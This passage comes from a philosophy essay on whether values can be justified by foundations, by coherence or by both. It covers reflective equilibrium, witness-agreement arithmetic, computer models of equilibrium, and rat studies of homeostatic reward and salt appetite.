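The inertia of ends resembles an older idea about judgments. The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. In his 1952 essay "Sense and Certainty," Nelson Goodman agreed that connections between statements can pass credibility along but can't create it, so some statements must have credibility that they don't get from others. But he thought these statements needed only initial credibility, not certainty, and that we could withdraw any of them later. Israel Scheffler, who had studied with Goodman, described people as starting with many statements that they are inclined to accept to different degrees, and looking for a consistent system that preserves as much of this credibility as possible.

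"Initial" here refers to the order of support, not necessarily to time. A judgment someone first makes at fifty can have initial credibility if it has some support before she considers how it fits with her other judgments. Whether earlier judgments also deserve extra weight is a separate question. In his encyclopedia entry on reflective equilibrium, Knight contrasts Catherine Elgin, who gives people's starting commitments a weak presumption in their favour, with Michael DePaul, who gives them no priority. Elgin worries that people could otherwise make their views coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. DePaul wants to allow for moral conversions, in which someone comes to reject much of what she believed.

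Elgin (2005), in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, argues that if something seems true to us, we have a slight reason to think that it is. Her first argument is that people act on their beliefs, so the success of their actions is some evidence that the beliefs are true. Her second is that people learn which impressions to ignore. For example, someone whose premonitions never come true eventually stops trusting them.

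These grounds are weaker for values. A burglar who gets away with the jewels has evidence that his beliefs about the alarm were true, but no evidence that the jewels were worth stealing. Learning from experience is more promising. A woman who notices that she usually regrets what she decides when she is angry may come to distrust her anger. But regret involves a value judgment too, so she is using one such judgment to correct another.

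Richard Brandt objected that a firm moral conviction has no better status than a fiction, and that making fictions coherent doesn't make them credible. Knight replies in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that considered judgments are free of some common distortions, such as self-interest and factual error. Removing these distortions might bring people closer to the moral truth and is unlikely to take them further away. So the fact that someone makes a considered judgment is weak evidence for it, which can matter when there is no stronger evidence against it.

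This reply gives considered judgments some credibility, but may be too generous. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out that someone could calmly judge that killing at random is morally required. Knight answers in the encyclopedia that people should weed out such judgments during reflection, when all the relevant theories are available. Someone unshakeably committed to random killing may still end up with unreasonable views, but so may a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't explain why the judgment in favour of random killing should have counted for anything to begin with.

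If even faint judgments have some credibility, enough of them can outweigh a firm one. In a slightly simplified version of Knight's example, two principles each give verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone is weakly inclined to accept the first principle's verdicts in nine cases but is completely sure of the second's verdict in the tenth. If she considered only the judgments she was sure of, she would choose the second principle because of a single case. Knight thinks she should consider her judgments about all ten, although he allows that her one firm judgment might still outweigh the others.

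### The crossword

Susan Haack's foundherentism is the best-known theory that combines the two approaches. She compares a person's evidence to a crossword puzzle. According to the University of Southampton's *Justification*, an answer is better supported when it fits the answers that cross it, but solvers also need the clues, because they can't solve a puzzle by filling the grid with any words that fit. In Haack's comparison, experience corresponds to the clues, and a person's other beliefs to the answers she has already written in.

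Suppose a three-letter answer across has the clue "pet", a three-letter answer down has the clue "vehicle", and they share their first letter. The solver is deciding between CAT and DOG for the across answer. CAR gives her some reason to choose CAT, because CAR has support of its own from the clue "vehicle". If she had written in CAR only because it fits with CAT, it couldn't make CAT more credible.

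In *Reply to BonJour*, Haack (1997) says that how justified a person is in believing something depends on how strongly her evidence supports the belief, how secure her other reasons are independently of that belief, and how much of the relevant evidence she has. Because her reasons must be independently secure, she cannot count a belief as support for itself, but any of her beliefs can still help support others.

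We can ask the same questions about a moral judgment. Suppose a mother feels it would be wrong to read her son's diary. Her judgment fits her belief that teenagers need some privacy. She should ask whether she has grounds for that belief apart from her feeling about the diary, such as her memories of her own adolescence. She should also ask whether she has overlooked anything relevant, such as signs that her son is in danger.

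Cain's undergraduate thesis, *Moral Foundherentism* (2013), makes this extension by giving moral intuitions the role that experience has in Haack's theory. On this view, moral beliefs need some support from intuition to be justified at all, but each can also gain support from other beliefs, moral or non-moral.

The comparison is less convincing if intuitions are more like answers than clues. The setter writes the clues, and the solver can't change them to suit her answers, but the mother's feeling about the diary may simply reflect what she already believes about privacy. Scientists can also explain how vision works and when it goes wrong, whereas nobody has a comparable explanation of moral intuition. Cain discusses Norman Daniels's reply that we needed a lot of theory before we could explain why observations are reliable, and may not yet have enough moral theory to do the same for intuitions.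 That reply only gives us a reason to keep looking for an explanation.

Haack denies that her view is a kind of foundationalism, which she defines as the view that support runs only from basic beliefs to the rest. Once foundationalists admit that experience may not fully justify a basic belief, she sees no reason for them to deny that other beliefs could add to its support. Those who accept this hold what she calls "feeble foundationalism", which allows other beliefs to strengthen a basic belief's justification but not to contribute to its initial justification. She thinks this restriction is arbitrary, because nobody could believe that there is a dog in the room without also having other beliefs about dogs.

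Her example shows that people need some beliefs in order to have others, but not that the first beliefs support the others. A child must know what promises are before it can seem to her that breaking one is wrong, but that knowledge need not be part of the reason why breaking one is wrong. Feeble foundationalists can therefore say that the child's judgment has some support of its own, even though she needs other beliefs in order to make it.

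### Whether reflective equilibrium is already a mixture

Knight argues that reflective equilibrium also combines the two approaches. He imagines two equally coherent packages of moral principles, judgments and background theories that contradict each other, with nothing outside the packages favouring either one. After full reflection, he accepts the first and rejects the second. Coherence can't explain why he should favour the first. Knight thinks he should favour it because he believes it, and that belief therefore provides some of the justification.

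The example resembles the tie that Thagard and Verbeurgt's method produces when no item has a weight of its own. Knight calls the role of belief foundationalist and thinks it is perhaps more fundamental than the role of coherence. A set of statements that nobody believed would have little justification, however well they fitted together, while a set of beliefs might be justified even if they were unconnected. But coherence can still decide between equally attractive sets of beliefs, as when a unified set explains a person's views better than an unconnected one.

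A coherentist could reply that Knight has found a condition for having a justified belief but not a source of justification. A person must hold a belief to be justified in holding it, but holding it does not help justify it, just as a runner must enter a race to win it but gains no advantage over the other runners by entering. On this account, Knight would have been equally justified if he had accepted the second package after the same reflection.

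Knight himself grants that another person could follow the same procedure and reach the opposite conclusion. If believing the first package is evidence for it, then he has a reason to prefer it, and reflective equilibrium does have a foundationalist element. If it isn't, then he merely happens to have ended up with that package. His reply to Brandt commits him to the first option, but the evidence that belief provides is weak, and anyone who accepted the second package would have the same kind of evidence for it.

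### Infinitism as another response

Peter Klein, the best-known defender of infinitism, thinks that a justified belief requires an endless series of available reasons, but that the person doesn't have to think through them all. She can stop when she has given as many reasons as the situation calls for, and resume if someone raises a new doubt. Kate might stop after explaining that surgery relieves pain, but Klein would say she needs a further reason if someone asks why that matters.

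A modest foundationalist can agree that everything can be questioned. But she thinks Kate's judgment that pain is bad has some support before Kate has found any further reason for it, whereas Klein thinks the judgment is justified only if further reasons are available.

### What is left to disagree about

Van Cleve asks whether foundationalists and coherentists now meet in the middle. Most foundationalists are now modest ones and let coherence strengthen basic beliefs, while many coherentists accept that coherence needs some initially credible material to work on. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Roderick Firth suggested that foundationalism claims, at a minimum, that some beliefs have some support that doesn't come from coherence, even if a lack of coherence can remove it. Elgin is a foundationalist by that definition but not by Haack's, because Elgin lets support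 run in every direction. *The Structure of Justification* is less strict than Haack and leaves open whether a basic belief can also have support from other beliefs. Elgin says it doesn't ultimately matter whether we call her theory coherentist.

But some disagreements would remain whatever labels we used, including one about which judgments have initial credibility. In her earlier book *Considered Judgment*, Elgin gave some initial credibility to everything a person believes, including the products of wishful thinking. Foundationalists usually restrict it to what seems true to someone in perception, memory or reflection. In her 2005 essay, Elgin gives extra weight to perception, but only because we have learned that relying on it produces systems that stay coherent as new experiences arrive. Van Cleve objects that a person with a one-track mind could find that her fantasies stay coherent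 with her later ones. The problem is at least as serious for values, since someone who trusts his resentment may keep finding new things to resent.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a justified system must retain some initial credibility. Elgin allows the system to leave out the commitments that helped to justify it. Baumberger and Brun, whose account of reflective equilibrium is otherwise close to hers, require enough of the final commitments to have some credibility independent of coherence. Their requirement would prevent a person from giving up her starting points one by one until only coherence supported her values.

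Another dispute is whether anything is immune to revision. Van Cleve thinks that some principles of logic must be, because we could hardly say what coherence was if we were willing to accept contradictions. He may be right, but such a principle wouldn't help anyone looking for a foundation for her values. Kate, for example, can't work out whether to become a surgeon from the principle that a statement and its denial can't both be true.

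The most important disagreement is about how much credibility a judgment can have by itself. Van Cleve uses Bonjour's distinction between moderate foundationalism, on which a basic belief can have enough support by itself for knowledge, and weak foundationalism, on which it has only a little and needs coherence to provide the rest. He argues for the moderate version, partly because people can't use the fact that their experiences agree unless they already know that they are having those experiences. In a later reply, Elgin argues that people can be uncertain even about which experiences they are having. For example, while waiting on a platform, she may be unsure whether she seems to hear a distant train or only imagines that she does. If nobody else reacts and no train comes, she may decide that she imagined it.

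For most people, how much credibility a judgment starts with makes little practical difference. A walker who finds a stranger with a broken leg will judge that the stranger's pain is bad, and nearly everything else she values will agree. But it could matter for a prison guard who was brought up to despise prisoners and whose other values all fit with his contempt. Suppose that one day a prisoner's suffering strikes him as bad. According to a moderate foundationalist, this judgment may be justified enough to act on unless something defeats it, and his prejudices probably couldn't defeat it if they have no justification themselves. If his judgment has only a little credibility and his prejudices have some too, coherence may favour dismissing it. Elgin could say that he should keep it if he has reason to trust reactions of this kind, but his upbringing may have taught him to see them as weakness.

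## Whether coherence alone can justify a set of values

A prison guard's contempt for prisoners fits well with his other values. He admires obedience, thinks suffering teaches people a lesson, and despises colleagues who are gentle. The prison doctor values kindness, thinks suffering makes people worse, and admires the gentle colleagues he despises. Her values may fit together just as well as his. If coherence alone justified values, both sets of values would then be equally justified.

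Coherentism about beliefs faces the alternative systems objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that for every coherent system there could be another that is just as coherent but incompatible with it. The objection doesn't require anyone to hold the rival system. If someone could hold it with equal coherence, coherence gives us no reason to think the first system is the true one.

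T. M. Scanlon replies in a Harvard course handout, *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), that if the doctor learns the guard has reached a different equilibrium, she should ask why. She may find that he started from other judgments or resolved a conflict differently, and this may lead her to revise her own view. But she need not call his values justified unless she thinks his starting points and all his later steps were sound. Scanlon then considers two people who have examined each other's reasoning and still disagree. The doctor and the guard will each say that the other's starting points are unsound. Each then treats some judgments as having an authority that coherence doesn't explain.

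Another reply is that both are justified, since people can be justified in believing something false. This is easy to accept when they have different evidence, as when one juror missed a day of the trial, but harder when they know all the same facts.

### Opinions with nothing behind them

Richard Brandt thought the problem with reflective equilibrium was its starting points. He compared moral convictions to fictions and complained that the method seemed to be only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted in Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). Suppose a guard who despises his prisoners and humiliates them daily also believes that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence. These conflict, so he decides that humiliation isn't punishment. His views are now more consistent, but he has no better reason for his contempt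 than before.

Beisbart and Brun answer that the process can change more than Brandt allowed, because it brings in background theories. For example, people who expect a coin to land heads after a run of tails often give up that expectation once they accept probability theory. If the guard learned that harsh treatment makes prisoners more likely to reoffend, he might likewise stop believing that suffering teaches them a lesson, though he could still despise them.

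Norman Daniels had a more general reply to the charge that our starting judgments lack credibility. Critics often compare moral judgments unfavourably with observation reports, which he thought was the wrong comparison. A witness who says a car was red will defend her report by saying that the light was good, while a woman who says a dismissal was unfair will talk about what the employee did and hardly at all about the conditions in which she made her judgment. In this respect, moral judgments are more like theoretical claims. Daniels also thought the objection was premature, since we will develop the moral theory needed to answer it only as we get closer to a wide equilibrium.

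Daniels seems right about the comparison, but the woman's reasons rest on further value judgments, whose credibility is also in question. His second point lets anyone put off defending their judgments, including the guard, who can say that a finished theory will one day show that his contempt is a reliable response to worthless people.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue from the case of a man who calmly judges that killing at random is morally required. His judgment meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. Suppose he then follows the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and reaches an equilibrium that includes this judgment. Kelly and McGrath think his view is still unreasonable, so they conclude that following the method perfectly isn't enough to make a view reasonable.

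A defender could let people start only from judgments they are justified in making. That would exclude the killer's judgment, but we would then need an account, from outside the method, of what justifies a judgment before the method begins. Beisbart and Brun instead question how much we should expect of the method. They think no method can turn every starting point into a sensible result, and that someone can be justified in believing what others know to be false. They add that some people who start badly will never reach an equilibrium. These points are reasonable, but the killer in Kelly and McGrath's example does reach one, and most people would hesitate to call him justified in any sense that matters for what he is about to do.

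### What agreement between witnesses can add

Coherentists argue that weak starting points can together provide strong support. In 1946, C. I. Lewis compared coherence to the agreement of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be poor evidence, but if the witnesses were all wrong, they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Lewis thought each witness still needed a little credibility, but Laurence BonJour, in his 1985 coherentist book, thought Lewis's example showed that they needed none.

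Suppose there are ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty, and two independent witnesses name the same one. If each witness is right 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, both will name the culprit in 10 cases out of 1,000 and the same innocent suspect in 90. They are therefore right in 10 of the 100 cases where they agree, so their agreement doesn't change the probability that the suspect they name is guilty.

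If each is right 30 per cent of the time, and mistakes fall evenly on the nine innocent suspects, both name the culprit in 90 cases out of 1,000 and the same innocent suspect in about 54. When they agree, they are right about 62 per cent of the time. A third witness makes the difference larger:

| How often each witness is right | After one report | After two that agree | After three that agree |
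|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 62% | 86% |

The reason is clearer in terms of odds. Let r be how likely a witness is to name a suspect who is guilty, divided by how likely she is to name him if he is innocent. For independent witnesses:

odds after two reports = odds before × r × r

For the better witnesses, r is 0.3 divided by 0.078, or about 3.9. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 9, rise to 3 to 7 after one report, and reach about 5 to 3 after two. For witnesses who guess, r is 1, so the odds stay the same however many reports we add. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind in 1997, and Erik Olsson proved a more general version in 2002. Lewis was therefore right, if independence means that once we know whether the suspect is guilty, one witness's report gives no information about what the other will say.

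The result depends on that proviso. If the second witness copies the first, the second report adds nothing, and the probability stays at 30 per cent. The result also depends on mistakes being spread evenly. Suppose the witnesses are still right 30 per cent of the time, but whenever they are wrong about someone else's crime they blame the same notorious thief. If they both name the thief, the probability that he did it falls from 10 per cent to 2, because they are more likely to name him when he is innocent than when he is guilty.

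Some philosophers have tried to rescue Bonjour's position. Huemer came to think his own refutation was mistaken, and proposed a weaker condition for a witness to have no credibility alone, which is that her report is worthless if the other witness doesn't back it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under this condition and Huemer's looser definition of independence, agreement can give support. But nobody has shown that it must. Ted Poston argues that the result is an artefact of using probability at all, and that a theory like Thagard's, which measures coherence by how well claims explain one another, escapes it.

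Roche offers a simpler solution in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. Coherentists deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, but he thinks they can still accept that beliefs have individual credibility. Someone's believing a thing might make it more likely to be true, even if she isn't yet justified in believing it. This makes coherentism compatible with the arithmetic, but then something other than coherence has to explain why her beliefs are more likely to be true than guesses.

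### Whether more coherence means more truth

Even when witnesses are credible, a more coherent set of claims may not be more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it often isn't. In the encyclopedia's illustration of their argument, Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. Rick's claim makes the set more coherent, but the three claims can't be more likely to all be true than the first two are, since the third might be false.

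This overlooks what we learned from Rick's speaking. Luc Bovens and Olsson pointed out that we should judge the larger set given all three reports, and they gave an example in which the larger set is then both more coherent and more probable. If penguins were the only birds that couldn't fly, for instance, Rick's claim would add no risk, because any flightless bird would have to be a penguin. If Rick is at all reliable, his report would then make the whole story more probable than it was before he spoke.

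Two later results are more damaging. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared pairs of sets, each containing three claims from three equally reliable witnesses. The following made-up figures show how their proof works:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given better witnesses | All true, given worse witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 61% | 31% |
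| Second set | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 66% | 29% |

The four middle columns give the probabilities before anyone speaks. The better witnesses are a fifth as likely to make a claim if it is false as if it is true, and the worse ones are half as likely. The better witnesses would hardly ever make two or three false claims between them, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more common in the first set. With the worse witnesses, the chance of two or three false claims matters more, and the first set as a whole is more likely to be true.

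Suppose a measure of coherence depends only on how probable the claims are, separately and in combination. The witnesses' reliability then cannot affect how it ranks the two sets. Whether it ranks the first set above the second, below it, or level with it, the ranking will fail to match the probabilities at some level of reliability. So no such measure can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true.

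Olsson's theorem concerns two witnesses who make the same claim. He compares versions of this case in which the claim was more or less probable beforehand. If a measure of coherence distinguishes between the versions, he can set the probability that the witnesses are reliable so that the more coherent version is less probable. Bovens and Hartmann instead keep the initial probability the same for both sets of claims.

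These results assume that the witnesses are independent and individually credible, and that coherence depends only on what they claim. The first two assumptions favor the coherentist, so dropping them wouldn't obviously help her. She could restrict the comparison to sets that are alike in more respects, but if she holds enough fixed, more coherence will mean more truth simply because of how she chose the comparisons.

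Coherence can still serve as a rule of thumb. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the established measures of coherence. Olsson also points out that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider. If a father believes that hitting children is always wrong and that he was right to hit his son, at least one of those beliefs is mistaken, whatever the truth about hitting children.

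### What could count as a witness to value

Suppose three nurses agree with the doctor that the guard is treating a prisoner badly. By the arithmetic above, their agreement supports her judgment only if each nurse is more likely to think the treatment is bad when it is than when it isn't. We can sometimes check a witness's record of identifying suspects against confessions or DNA, but we can check someone's record on values only against other value judgments.

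Independence is also hard to find. One person's values come largely from the same upbringing and temperament, so their agreement is rather like that of witnesses who have talked beforehand. Two guards who trained under the same instructor may both despise prisoners for that reason alone. Agreement between societies that have had little contact is better evidence, but people everywhere share a biology that might incline them to the same mistakes. Sharon Street uses evolution to argue that this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks values don't depend on us.

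The best candidate for a reliable witness is probably a person in pain, since it is hard to see who could better judge whether her pain is bad. But if we trust her judgment before asking how it fits with her other values, we have accepted modest foundationalism.

These issues matter most to realists, who hold that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks. For them, coherence justifies values only if it is evidence of what is really worth pursuing. So realists have to answer the objection from rival systems, explain where credibility comes from, and accept that more coherence need not mean more truth.

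Street, who is not a realist, argues in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) that a person has a reason to do something when the judgment that she has this reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Part of this scrutiny concerns the means to her ends. If a woman judges that she has most reason to catch the last train, and she can catch it only by leaving the party now, she can't coherently deny that she has any reason to leave. On this view, a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own values together with the ordinary facts, so coherence is not evidence about an independent fact.

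The troubling implication of this view is clearest in Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which discusses Allan Gibbard's imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula. He wants above all to make other people suffer. He is not mistaken about the facts, and none of his other values gives him grounds to object. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people.

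She makes this somewhat easier to accept by asking us to imagine him properly. Actual cruel people nearly always care about other things, such as friends or their own reputations, and those values may give them reasons to stop. Someone who cared only about causing suffering would be more like an alien than anyone we have met, so we shouldn't trust our first reaction to him much. The rest of us would also have excellent reasons to lock him up. But many people are more certain that a victim's agony counts against torturing him, whoever the torturer is, than they are of any theory of reasons, and they will take Caligula as a counterexample.

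On Street's view, there is no independent fact for a person's values to be evidence of, so the witness arithmetic does not apply. She accepts that rival systems exist and does not have to treat this as an objection. She can reply to Brandt that a person's starting values are not meant as evidence, because they partly determine what reasons that person has. She would say the same about Kelly and McGrath's killer as she says about Caligula.

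Yet Street doesn't rely on coherence alone either. A fictional Caligula's values are perfectly coherent, but they give nobody a reason to torture, because nobody holds them. For Street, values get their authority from the fact that someone actually holds them, which plays a role rather like that of initial credibility for a realist. Her view also faces a difficulty when someone could make the same starting values coherent in two incompatible ways, because there may be no fact about which of the resulting reasons that person has.

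### A computer model of reflective equilibrium

Whether people would reach the same equilibrium from different starting points, or even from the same one, was for a long time a matter of guesswork. To make the question precise, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model. An imaginary agent considers a fixed list of sentences and their negations, some of which imply others. She accepts some of these sentences as her commitments, and she has a theory, which is a small set of sentences that serve as principles. The model gives her position a score:

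Z = (0.35 × account) + (0.55 × systematicity) + (0.10 × faithfulness)

Account is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is high if a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness is how much of her original commitments she keeps. She first chooses the theory that scores best with her present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. Every run must end in a stable state, because there are finitely many positions and the score never falls.

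A stable state need not be the best possible one, since the agent changes only one part of her position at a time. Beisbart and colleagues ran the model 500 times from random starting points with seven sentences. In 95 per cent of the runs, the agent ended in a state with the highest possible score, and 75 per cent of these states were full equilibria, in which the theory implied everything she accepted and nothing else. Another 500 runs used only four starting points and varied the weights in the formula, and the figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent.

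In one of their examples, a single starting point leads to rival equilibria. The agent begins with five claims, none of which implies another. One principle would explain three of them and contradict a fourth, and a second principle would do the same for a different three. The principles are incompatible, but each leads to an equally good full equilibrium, and the agent chooses between them at random.

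In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) tested how far the outcome depends on the starting commitments, using a version of the model that put more weight on account. He generated 13,000 random patterns of implication and gave each to two agents with different starting commitments. About half of the 26,000 agents could reach a full equilibrium. Of those, 77 per cent could reach only one, so for nearly a quarter the outcome depended on how they broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium, but it was the same one for both agents in only 27 per cent of these pairs.

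The process brought agents closer together. Freivogel found that, among all pairs in which both agents could reach a full equilibrium, 7 per cent of starting positions were compatible, compared with 31 per cent of final positions. He attributes the increase mainly to systematicity, which favours a small number of powerful theories. But a few pairs started with compatible commitments and ended with incompatible ones.

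Freivogel then took 30 of these patterns and tried every possible starting point, 2,186 for each. In a typical pattern, about 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but they reached only 22 different ones. He concludes that the method does not let just anything count as justified. However, in all 30 patterns, every sentence was accepted in one equilibrium and its negation in another, so someone could defend any particular claim by choosing the right starting point.

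This is a problem for a realist who relies on coherence alone. Reducing hundreds of starting points to 22 equilibria helps little if the equilibria contradict one another, because at most one of two contradictory views is true. The bigger problem for Street is that 23 per cent of successful agents had starting commitments that allowed more than one outcome.

The model is still a long way from real moral thinking. Its sentences have no content, and its agents never learn that others disagree with them. It also gives every commitment equal credibility, so it can't show what would happen if some had more. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) uses a different model, in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and finds that communities still rarely settle on a small number of them. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*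 compares four variants of the original model and finds that how well each performs depends heavily on the set-up. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the finding that agents with different starting points often end up in different places.

### When the best system is out of reach

With seven sentences, a computer can check every position. Freivogel mentions a real attempt to justify a moral principle by this method that involved more than a hundred elements. That would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ positions, too many to check individually. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledged this kind of difficulty, and Elijah Millgram turned it into an objection in *Coherence: The Price of the Ticket* (2000). He used Thagard's definition of coherence because he considered it the clearest available.

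Millgram argues that getting close to the best score is not enough, because a division can do so and still be very different from the best division. In the earlier example about lying, once "prevent harm" had some weight of its own, the best division scored 10, and the division that accepted exactly what the best one rejected scored 9. A method that guarantees 87.8 per cent of the highest score could therefore return the opposite of the right answer. Even if the most coherent set of values were certain to be true, a person whose values were 90 per cent as coherent would have no assurance that any of them were true.

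The objection affects Street differently. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what would withstand complete scrutiny, and they may never be able to work this out. This isn't absurd, since realists also allow that there are truths nobody will discover. But it weakens one attraction of her view, which was that it made it less mysterious how people can know what they have reason to do.

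Beisbart and Brun treat equilibrium as an ideal that people can approach without reaching it. This idea is plausible if getting closer means removing contradictions or finding principles that explain more, but it doesn't answer Millgram's objection if the aim is truth. They think the aim is instead to understand a subject through a theory, and that an imperfect theory can give some understanding, as outdated scientific theories do. It isn't obvious that this holds for values. Newton's theory helps us understand the planets partly because it is nearly right about where they go. A simple and wide-ranging theory on which random killing was acceptable would give us little understanding of morality if random killing is wrong.

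Michael DePaul defends the method without claiming that it leads to the truth. According to the handout, he argues that any alternative would have a person stop reflecting, ignore some of her beliefs for no reason, or refuse to believe what her reflections support, and that each is irrational. This is a good argument for the doctor to keep reflecting, and an equally good one for the guard, but it doesn't show that either will end up with better values.

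Beisbart and Brun go further and give up the claim that coherence is enough. On their account, a person's final commitments must also respect the ones she started with, her theory must have virtues such as simplicity and wide scope, and some of her final commitments must have credibility that doesn't come from coherence. They accept that this is a weak form of foundationalism. They argue that a person can expect her commitments to have such credibility because people are reasonably good at telling what is credible, and that everyone except a sceptic about justification has to assume they are.

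That is a strong reply for beliefs in general, but a sceptic about values alone will want a reason to think that people are good at telling which value judgments are credible. Beisbart and Brun also leave open how much independent credibility a set of commitments needs. We could work out the effect of agreement in the case of the ten suspects because we knew that each witness was right 30 per cent of the time, but nobody has such a figure for the judgment that cruelty is wrong.

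## Whether biological needs stay fixed and determine other goals

If coherence can't justify a set of values by itself, bodily needs are an obvious candidate for the missing support, because everyone has them and nobody chose them. Even the doctor and the prison guard, who disagree about almost everything of value, both get hungry. To serve as a base, these needs would have to stay the same while other goals changed, and those goals would have to depend on them. Whether bodily needs meet these conditions is an empirical question, and much of the best evidence comes from studies of rats.

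### Reward as a return to balance

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) presents the theory most favourable to a fixed base. Bodies keep their temperature, blood sugar and water close to ideal levels, called set points, and biologists call this process homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin combine this idea with reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from rewards which actions to repeat. Theorists of reinforcement learning usually take it for granted that some things are rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points.

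They call the overall imbalance "drive":

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first variable, h₁* is its set point, and so on for the others. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The exponents n and m are free parameters, but the theory gives the intended results only if n > m > 1.

With one variable, n = 4 and m = 2, drive is simply the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose an animal's set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3:

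| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The same meal is worth a lot to a hungry animal and less to a slightly hungry one. It has negative value for an animal that is nearly full, because eating it would take the animal past its set point.

One need can also make satisfying another less rewarding. If the animal at level 4 is also 6 units from its set point for water, its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9, before the meal and √(3⁴ + 6⁴), or about 37.1, after it, so the meal is worth about 13.8 instead of 27. This fits evidence that one need can suppress the pursuit of another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

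The paper contains two small errors about the exponents, neither of which affects the main result. It describes drive as the straight-line distance from the set points when both exponents are 1, but with several variables, drive is then the sum of the separate distances. A later calculation uses squared distances, but the stated ratio between the exponents would not produce them.

According to that result, an agent that seeks as much reward as possible, and prefers rewards sooner, will also keep its body as close to balance as possible. Suppose one animal goes from level 4 to 7 and then to 10, while another falls from 4 to 1 before a huge meal takes it to 10. If we add up the rewards, both get 36, because the second animal's larger gain makes up for its earlier loss. But if a reward one step later counts for only 90 per cent as much, the first gets 35.1 and the second gets 27.9. An agent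 that prefers earlier rewards will therefore avoid the dangerous route.

If all motivation worked like this, goals would have the structure that foundationalists describe. Animals would value returning to their set points, and would value other things, such as a light that signals food, because they had learned that these helped. The theory also explains some behaviour that seems to serve no present need. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

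Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, which leaves out company and novelty. They also note that, from an evolutionary perspective, survival may be a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. So even on the most favourable theory, bodily needs are the basis for only some of an animal's goals.

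### Wanting salt for the first time

To meet a need, an animal has to know what would help. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate this. In one experiment they describe, thirsty animals pecked at a key that delivered water to their mouths but showed no interest in one that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. Animals also seek out saccharin, which contains no calories. They seem to pursue the experience of eating or drinking, which usually accompanies meeting the need, though either can occur without the other.

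Some of these links between needs and tastes may be innate. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever appeared with a sound, and then a tube put a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A different lever appeared before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the wall opposite it.

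The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting. They showed no extra interest in the other two levers, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active.

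When the rats tasted the salty solution again, they responded much as they did to sugar. That night they drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml normally. Several days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever no longer attracted them.

Past pleasure can't explain why the rats wanted the lever, since saltiness had never given them any. They had learned that the lever meant saltiness, and their new need made saltiness attractive. The study was small, and Robinson and Berridge allow that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever could be attractive. But the study is good evidence that a need can create a goal immediately, even when everything the animal has learned counts against that goal.

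This supports the idea of a biological base, but the base can't be a liking for salt, which came and went within a week. The disposition to want salt when sodium was low stayed the same.

### Learning what to want when hungry

A second group of experiments seems to show the opposite. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes how Bernard Balleine taught hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Balleine then let some of the rats eat as much ordinary food as they liked, and gave all of them the lever again. The lever now delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about the pellets during the test.

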